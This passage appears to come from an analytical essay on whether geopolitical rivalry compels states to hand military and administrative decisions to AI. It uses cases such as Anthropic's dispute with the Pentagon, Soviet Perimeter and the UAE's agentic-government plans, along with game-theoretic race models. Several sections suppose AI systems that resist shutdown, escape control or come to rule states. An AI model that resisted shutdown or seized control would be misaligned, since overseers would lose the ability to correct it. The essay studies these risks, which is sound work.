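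The company's chief executive refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, so he was not rejecting autonomous weapons in principle. He objected that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards don't yet exist. He also wrote that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

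In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. In June President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use of their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse expects the full court to grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

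The quarrel is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it appears. The government pushed a supplier hard, with a deadline and a threat, to give up a limit on delegation, but China made no demand of either party. Hegseth could reply that he pushed because of rivalry with China, and his strategy supports that reply. Yet Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models, the kind of AI that Anthropic sells, would at present add much to autonomous weapons, which need narrow software that an army can test thoroughly. If they are right, the Pentagon would have lost little fighting power by accepting the limit.

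Both sides also appealed to reliability. Amodei feared that an unreliable model would endanger soldiers and civilians. The appeals court majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation. A commander has reason to worry about both risks, which have little to do with how fast China's machines are.

### Decisions with time to spare

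Seconds matter at the last of Horowitz and Kahn's stages, when a weapon engages a target, but seldom at the first. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before announcing a naval blockade of Cuba. Several had initially favoured air strikes, and the delay gave them time to change their minds. A faster system might have given Kennedy the initial answer, air strikes, sooner. Planning a campaign or choosing which bridges to destroy also usually takes days, and a staff can use AI to speed up that work while the general still makes the decisions.

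A defender of premise 4 could answer that small delays add up. If one army plans its next attack in an hour and the other needs a day, the slower army will always be responding to a situation that has already changed. That is a good reason to give planners better software, but it is a reason to remove the general only if the general's own decision takes up most of the day, which is unlikely when the staff work takes far longer than the decision.

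Commanders also want weapons that do what they expect. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The army had delegated to the system for speed and lost friendly aircraft as a result. It kept the Patriot because enemy missiles were a real threat.

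Such caution has limits. Scharre points out that armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because they were short of time. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 marines. A military that believes it is in a race may accept an unreliable machine it would otherwise reject.

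American politicians are divided over how much discretion to leave to commanders. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn count dozens of pages on the subject in the Senate's draft defence bill and think much of it is too detailed. Legislators in the country with the largest military budget evidently don't believe that competition leaves them no choice.

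### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear command is the hardest case, because leaders have little time to decide and a mistake could kill millions. A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could kill them before they ordered a response. If premise 4 applies to the most serious decisions, we would expect the Soviet Union to have let a machine decide whether to retaliate.

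It came close. The Perimeter system entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) and the Soviet officers who later described the system, it worked roughly as follows.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
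4. If it detected explosions and the high command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then fire special rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version without the officers but did not build it. In the system they built, machines would establish that the country was under attack and that its leaders were probably dead, but people would make the final decision. The system also reduced the pressure to act quickly, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow in any case could wait to see whether a warning was real. One false warning came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

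A weaker nuclear state has more reason to leave officers out of the decision to retaliate. Suppose it has a few dozen missiles on land, no submarines at sea and one leader whom everyone else must obey. A single surprise attack might destroy most of the missiles, kill the leader and cut the telephone lines. Automated retaliation would at least ensure that the surviving missiles were fired. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which an attack that endangers its nuclear command leads to a strike "automatically and immediately". The law doesn't require a computer, since officers with standing orders could launch the strike.

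Standing orders are the main alternative to automation, and richer states have used them for decades. Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, saying what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letter is kept in a safe on board. This solves the same problem as Perimeter, but it requires a submarine that the enemy can't find and a captain whom the prime minister trusts, so a dictator who has neither may prefer an automated system.

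In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and China joined the United States in a statement on human control in 2024. All four have submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so they gave up little by making these commitments.

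A state that automated its retaliation would still have to convince its enemies that it had. The Lowy Institute recounts Horowitz's thought experiment in which the American ships around Cuba in 1962 fire automatically on any vessel that crosses the blockade line. The threat might have deterred Moscow, but only if Moscow believed the ships were automatic, and it could easily have suspected a bluff. The Soviet Union kept its own retaliation system, Perimeter, secret instead of trying to convince its enemies that it existed. The American public first read about it in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

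## Whether rivalry between states also pushes civil government to automate

Officials who decide on tax refunds and building permits don't have 30 seconds to stop a missile. A rival gains nothing directly if a permit takes a month, so the speed argument for automating weapons doesn't apply to most of civil government. Any pressure from abroad has to work indirectly, through money and industry:

1. Military power rests on revenue, industry and an administration that can collect money and spend it competently.
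2. A state that improves these with AI can afford stronger forces.
3. Its rivals must reform their own administrations or fall behind.
4. To keep up, they have to let AI make administrative decisions, as premise 4 requires.

Hendrycks and colleagues assume the second step when they write that automating labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. Such an advantage would build slowly. Suppose two rivals begin with equal economies and always spend the same share of GDP on defence. If AI helps one grow by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the faster-growing state's defence budget will be about 22 per cent larger than its rival's after twenty years. The slower state would eventually have to respond, but it would have years to see what worked for its rival and look for other ways to catch up.

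### How war built the European tax state

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war drew European rulers "willy-nilly" into taxing the people they controlled and helping the merchants and bankers who could lend to them. The rulers did not set out to create national states. They wanted to win their next war and needed tax collectors to raise money for it, and the collectors stayed on when it ended. The claim about automation likewise holds that rivalry produces an outcome none of the rivals intends.

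Britain fits this account well. According to the historian John Brewer, its excise service, which taxed goods such as beer, grew from about 1,200 officials in 1690 to about 4,900 in 1783, during a century of repeated wars with France. France had far more people but a worse system of taxing and borrowing. When Prussia invaded the Dutch Republic in 1787, France could not afford to help its Dutch allies. Poor administration can therefore reduce a great power's influence abroad, though in France's case this took decades.

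Rivals under similar pressure built different kinds of administration. Tilly described several routes in his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. Dutch leaders could borrow from rich merchants and needed few officials of their own, whereas Russia's rulers built a large bureaucracy to force resources out of a poor countryside. Duck of Minerva (2013) warns against reducing the book to the slogan "more war, more state".

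The analogy is weaker outside early modern Europe. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, notes that states elsewhere formed much faster and in a very different security and economic setting. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies at first responded to military pressure by lowering taxes. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's mechanism, arguing that leaders maximise their resources however much outside competition they face. If so, a finance ministry would want software that finds undeclared income even if the country had no rivals.

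The best statistical evidence for the first three steps comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad measured the concentration of power with a score that runs from 0, when all states have equal resources, to 1, when one state has them all. They expected states to compete harder when the score was low. When the score fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, which is about 31 per cent faster. They also studied Sweden's first railways and found that growing international competition had led policymakers to promote them.

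All countries have the same concentration score in a given year, so the roughly 80,000 observations contain less than two centuries of evidence about it. Milner and Solstad found the same relationship using yearly averages, but other changes over those years could explain part of it. They counted telephones and kilometres of track and did not record who made decisions. Their results support the claim that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology, but we can't tell from them whether rivalry leads officials to delegate.

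### When a state needs its citizens less

The rulers Tilly describes had to bargain with the people they taxed, some of whom gained parliaments and rights in return. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could undo this bargain. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run the economy and fight. Even autocrats have had to educate their workers, which helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

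If AI systems did most of the work and machines did the policing, a government would collect most of its taxes from the owners of those systems and would no longer need people to enforce its laws. It would then have less reason to listen to its people. It could still hold elections, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft legislation and explain the law, and voters would find it harder to influence the result.

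Competition between states could speed up the automation of civil government. In the past it often favoured states with educated and loyal populations, because such people made better workers and soldiers. Once machines can replace them, competition could favour states that spend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation to lose ground to those that give AI more power. They cite *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues in International Studies Quarterly (2024), which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

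There is some historical evidence that rulers concede more when they need more from their people, but the evidence that they take concessions back when the need disappears is more mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that fund themselves with oil revenue and can therefore ignore taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and in 2011 found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and remained one.

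The later steps are forecasts, since no state has yet used AI to end its dependence on its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. People who still vote, strike and staff the ministries could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually be displaced. That may be true of companies, but states rarely disappear, so a country could keep its human officials for a long time even if this made it poorer.

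### What civil governments had delegated by late 2026

Albania seems to have gone furthest in automating civil government, but its best-known step was largely symbolic. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, an AI system represented as a woman in traditional dress, his "minister" for public procurement. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) recounts that Diella began as a state agency's chatbot, built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama promised it would rid public tenders of corruption. A year later, prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging by the agency that built it, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026).

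Diella doesn't appear to have taken over the award of contracts. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the government's press agency, MIA, reports that the economy minister hopes to introduce AI in procurement by the following autumn. In 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella presents a new procurement system in a video message, which is closer to a spokesman's job than a minister's. By November 2026 Rama had announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

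Albania's stated reasons are corruption, cost and transparency, and no rival was threatening to overtake it in procurement. It does face some foreign pressure, but this comes from the European Union's conditions for membership, which require Albania to clean up its public spending, rather than from fear of an enemy. The agreement that the minister was announcing had "European Albania" in its title.

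The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target, which is to move half of its government's sectors, services and processes to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) within two years. Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that the cabinet has approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among the partners. Dubai has a separate programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

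The target doesn't specify how many decisions officials will give up. An agent that gathers documents for an official could count towards it as much as one that grants a licence. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the programme's slogan as "Human leads, AI enables". In April 2025 the cabinet also approved an office that would use AI to draft laws and propose amendments, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. The country's rulers likewise still decide which drafts become law.

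Officials justify these plans mainly by citing efficiency and global leadership. Seeking prestige may be sensible. PRCP's *Do military-technological advancements elevate international status of states?* describes two survey experiments, with 1,002 and 501 American respondents, in which advanced technology raised a country's status. Competing for prestige is a form of rivalry, but a country that comes second loses only admiration and does not lose territory.

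In the United States, rivalry appears more in the titles of policies than in the reasons for particular programmes. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, but the plan's section on government offices mostly promised efficiency and better service. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The stated aim is to reduce waste and fraud. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to hurry the clinician.

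American companies also have a commercial reason to describe AI as a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, told President Trump in an advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company at the time, Scale AI, sold its services to the government. Frequent talk of rivalry is therefore weak evidence that rivalry moves officials, although the commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong.

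In August 2025, China's State Council called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Early in 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" to help with paperwork and residents' complaints, each with a human official responsible for it. China's highest court told courts in 2022 that AI could assist judges but not replace them. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. They hope this will make the country stronger as well as richer, so rivalry probably plays some part, but it hasn't led them to let software judge cases.

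### Slow government and foreign punishment

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that American, Chinese and European technology strategies depend on each power's constitution, legal institutions and relations with private industry. Civil automation also seems to depend on domestic conditions. A government that wants cheaper services, fewer bribes or tighter control over its officials has reason to automate even without a rival. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list efficiency and control, alongside geopolitical competition, as reasons to automate. Domestic opposition can also stop automation, since the officials who would lose work or influence often help decide whether it goes ahead.

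Other countries rarely punish a state for slow administration. In 2018 an Italian civil case that went through every appeal took about seven years, yet Italy remained a member of NATO and one of the world's largest economies. The delays harmed Italian businesses. Foreign pressure came from the European Union, which made pandemic recovery money conditional on faster courts. Italy responded partly by hiring thousands of assistants for its judges, a way to catch up without letting software decide cases.

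A realist could answer that Italy can tolerate slow courts because its allies protect it, and that China and the United States can't. The example of eighteenth-century France supports this reply. But France needed an administration that could raise money, and a state can greatly improve its tax system without removing the officials who hear appeals. Accountability may even help it raise money, because lenders and taxpayers have more reason to trust a government they can challenge.

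### Why broad use matters more than delegation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a further reason to doubt that rivalry requires civil delegation. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises his view that a country gains more from spreading such technologies than from inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. Ding thinks this helps explain why the United States became the leading economy rather than Germany.

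If AI follows this pattern, a state would gain most by having thousands of clinics, schools and tax offices use it competently. Suppose software finds 10,000 suspicious tax returns, worth an average of £2,000 each to the treasury. If an official spends fifteen minutes checking each one, the checks take 2,500 hours, a year's work for about one and a half people. The state collects £20 million and pays perhaps £100,000 for the checks. Removing the official would add very little to the benefit of using the software.

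Ding (2023) told the Senate that his argument concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The argument therefore can't settle whether armies should delegate, but it applies well to civil government, because a better tax office could strengthen an army mainly through growth.

The best reply to Ding's argument here also comes from the history of electricity. Factories gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. An office that gives everyone an AI assistant but keeps every signature and committee may likewise gain little. To gain more, it might have to let software settle the simplest cases, such as a routine refund that matches an employer's records. It would gain much less from automating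 refusals and appeals, which are fewer, take more judgement and give people the most reason to want an official they can argue with.

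## Whether matching a rival makes a state safer

Letting AI make military decisions may be much riskier than letting software approve tax refunds, where mistakes lose some money and anger a few taxpayers. Other countries may also share the damage from military mistakes. Premise 5 holds that delegating still leaves a state safer than refusing. Realists can hardly object to testing this by asking whether delegating makes the state more likely to survive, since their theory says that states want survival most.

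A government may build an AI system in a hurry, or trust it with too much, and then lose control of it. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukrainian computers around the world. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. NotPetya could do little more than copy itself and wreck files. An AI system that could find new ways into computers and resist attempts to shut it down might do far more harm, including to countries that had never built one.

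Realists have no good reason to leave this danger out. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to all of humanity also threatens the survival of every nation.

Most writers on this danger focus on a race to build either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. A state can delegate many decisions to AI without having either. But Katzke and Futerman note that much of a superintelligent system's military value would come from its ability to act on its own, so a state that built one for war would also be delegating decisions to it.

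### A loss that falls on both sides

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state got 5 for delegating alone, 4 if both held back, 2 if both delegated and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose each state that delegates also creates an expected loss, *x*, for both states. This is the added chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to each state. If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 100, and one state's delegation adds a 1 per cent chance of it, *x* is 1.

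| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −*x*, 5 − *x* |
| **A delegates** | 5 − *x*, −*x* | 2 − 2*x*, 2 − 2*x* |

If B holds back, A gets 5 − *x* by delegating and 4 by holding back, so it should delegate only if *x* is below 1. If B delegates, A gets 2 − 2*x* by delegating too and −*x* by holding back, so it should delegate only if *x* is below 2. The next table gives A's payoffs for three values of *x*.

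| *x* | If B holds back, A gets | If B delegates, A gets | Best choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 by holding back, 4.5 by delegating | −0.5 by holding back, 1 by delegating | Delegate |
| 1.5 | 4 by holding back, 3.5 by delegating | −1.5 by holding back, −1 by delegating | Do what B does |
| 2.5 | 4 by holding back, 2.5 by delegating | −2.5 by holding back, −3 by delegating | Hold back |

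Below 1, each state always does better by delegating, even when delegation by both destroys nearly everything they could have had. At 0.9, both delegate and get 0.2 each instead of 4, because A counts only the loss that its own delegation causes A. It ignores the equal loss to B and cannot prevent the loss that B's delegation causes.

When *x* is between 1 and 2, the game is a stag hunt, and A should hold back if it thinks the chance of B holding back is greater than 2 − *x*. That threshold is 50 per cent when *x* is 1.5 and 10 per cent when *x* is 1.9. When *x* is above 2, A should hold back even if it is certain that B will delegate, because delegating too would only add to the danger. Premise 5 is therefore true when *x* is below 1 and false when it is above 2. Between those values, whether it is true depends on what the rival does.

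*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for superintelligence. In its model, nothing changes if no one builds it, and a state that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because the test is whether a state would build when its rival does not.

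Fear of losing does matter once the rival might build. Suppose holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, before subtracting *x*. The model's lower threshold stays at 1, but the upper one rises from 2 to 12. Between the two thresholds, both states could safely hold back together, but each would have to delegate if it expected the other to.

### Why governments can see the danger and still race

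Nobody knows how large *x* is. Rendall and colleagues report that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large risk to human existence or that it posed none. People also differ over how much risk is acceptable. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of that. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a chance above 10 per cent, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

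A government that worries about the danger can't protect itself from one that doesn't. Suppose A thinks *x* is 1.5 and B thinks it is 0.5. B will delegate whatever A does. If A realises this, it will delegate too, since delegating gives it −1 and holding back gives it −1.5. If A thinks *x* is 2.5, it will hold back, but B's system will still endanger it. A then has a strong reason to try to change B's mind or to stop B by other means.

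Governments can also agree about the danger but discount it because it is distant. If a loss of 2.5 would come in twenty years, a government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year will treat it as a loss of about 0.94, which is just low enough to make delegating the better choice whatever its rival does. A minister who expects to leave office in three years may discount the loss even more heavily.

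*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that two rival countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. Each decides whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and neglect safety. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, it gains 20 per cent of the difference of 80, or 16. If the shared harm from speeding up is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, both can hold back, provided that each expects the other to. If speeding up raises the chance of coming first only to 55 per cent, the threshold falls to 4.

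In this model, the shared cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country therefore adds no danger by speeding up after its rival has, so no shared cost is high enough to make restraint the best response to both of the rival's choices. That assumption is reasonable if the race ends with a single machine. If two armies run separate systems, every new system is another possible source of accidents, and the model with *x* for each state fits better. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives would change if a second hurried project increased the risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds that including risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

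### How rivals give up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of why competitors might take fewer precautions than any of them would like. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if teams don't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if they consider that as bad as a disaster.

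Suppose two teams don't know how skilled either of them is, and the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as giving up all precautions. At full enmity, which the model sets at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance falls to zero. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Realists who say that no state can trust another with superior power are in effect saying that enmity is high, which in this model makes the race more dangerous.

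If the two hostile teams learn how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks to catch up. Governments might therefore be safer if they let each other check their precautions but not how far ahead they are, though it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team takes part, so their model covers how carefully teams race, not whether they should race. It also includes no pause for testing after the winner finishes.

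### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

People who favour a race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a state that races faces three dangers in turn.

1. **War.** A rival that understands what is coming has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Secrecy probably won't prevent this, because the data centres and their electricity use would be visible. If the rival can steal the technology, it may not need to attack, but then the lead disappears.
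2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. To gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, it would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. **Power at home.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too. An American project meant to protect democracy could make a coup much easier.

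"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that rational states face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, and should prefer to hold back together. The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. Someone who expects AI to give only a modest military advantage can reject it, but also has much less reason to race.

One of their own examples shows how much trust an agreement can require. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building to less than 10 per cent. But if building also carried a 20 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building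 would rise to 28 per cent, and the United States would be safer holding back even without an agreement.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a state with slightly better AI may not be able to dominate a close rival. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But racing is never worse for a state than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. If the danger created by racing alone also lowered the racer's payoff, that payoff would fall below 3 and the game would become a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own.

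They reject the view that engineers could make a race safe by getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even an obedient AI could help someone seize power, and fear of it could lead a rival to attack. Many safety tests are also useful only if the developer is free to stop when a system fails them.

Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describe three dangers of racing: the state may lose, a war may start, and everyone may lose control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another's data centres over work that looked harmless. The risk of war is greatest when governments understand the technology. But leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously are also less likely to guard against losing control of it, so that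 risk may be greatest when governments don't understand the technology.

The third danger could also end anarchy, the condition from which realism starts. A state with a decisive advantage could rule the others, replacing anarchy with hierarchy. Rendall and colleagues write that if that state lost control of its AI, the AI might rule instead. States would then have an authority above them, but they could not rely on it for protection.

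Their main remedy is to share safety research, but in the model with *x*, the effect of sharing depends on whether states are already delegating. If research reduces *x* from 1.5 to 0.8, two states that had been holding back, with payoffs of 4 each, now have reason to delegate, and their payoffs fall to 0.4 each. For two states that were already delegating, the same research raises payoffs from −1 to 0.4 each. Safety research is clearly worth sharing once a race has begun, but before then, making delegation a little safer could remove the reason for restraint.

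### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear could prevent the most dangerous kind of race. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has reason not to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

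A rival could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or software. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb it. The owner could bury the data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep sabotage from leading to a wider war, the researchers want governments to make their likely responses clear, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

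Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth studying but doubt it would be stable. If AI makes data centres very hard to hack, missiles may be the only way left to threaten them. A government could also bomb the wrong data centre because it misjudged what its rival was doing there. Deterrence works only if each side believes the other takes the danger seriously enough to act, and officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy won't expect anyone to attack over it. Deterrence would probably also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without enormous data centres. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that an open race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they can't say which risk is greater.

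If sabotage works as planned, premise 5 is false for a bid for AI dominance, because the attempt would provoke an attack rather than make the state safer. The premise could still be true of routine military delegation, because destroying a data centre with a missile can't reverse an order that lets thousands of drones fire without approval.

### The case for a safety lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argued that the United States should race because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, a country two years ahead could spend a year making its AI safe and still be ahead, while one only a month ahead would feel pressure to skip safety tests. He also argued that the leader could negotiate international safety rules from a position of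 strength.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When all teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in skill divided by enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 produces a safety level of 0.25, and complete safety requires a lead of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough. But the lead has to come from greater skill, because a country that gets ahead by cutting corners gives up the safety it wanted the lead to provide.

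Supporters of racing can add that researchers learn more about safety from powerful systems than from weak ones, and that advanced AI could help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one. They also note that experts generally rate the security of AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five can stop the most determined state hackers, so a rival might steal the technology that gives a state its lead.

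Rendall and colleagues question whether the leading state would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has declared it wants global AI dominance, cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead. Aschenbrenner's argument is best suited to a country that is already well ahead and can protect its secrets, and is much less helpful to one that is level with its rival or behind.

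Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A state could do both without automating every decision that its rival automates.

### Weapons that carry little shared danger

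The argument from shared danger doesn't apply well to most weapons that armies automate now. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles can't copy itself onto another country's computers. If it fails, it may hit a friendly aircraft, but a country on the other side of the world is no worse off. For such a weapon, *x* may be close to zero, in which case the original prisoner's dilemma remains, if its payoffs were right. Katzke and Futerman leave military drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements.

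Even then, an army has to consider the damage its weapons might do to its own side. The thresholds of 1 and 2 don't change if the loss falls only on the state that delegates, because only its own loss affects its choice. An army would reject a drone that too often attacks its own troops, even without a treaty or any concern for humanity. But this reason for restraint with drones may not last, because an army can test and improve them in ways that would not be safe with a superintelligence.

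Automated forces may also be dangerous only when both sides have them, as in the flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Suppose this danger lowers each side's payoff by 3, but only if both have delegated. A state that delegates alone gets 5, which is better than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. If its rival has already delegated, it should hold back, because it gets 0 by holding back and −1 by delegating too. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Matching the rival is the worse response in either case, but each state has reason to automate early and make sure the other knows it.

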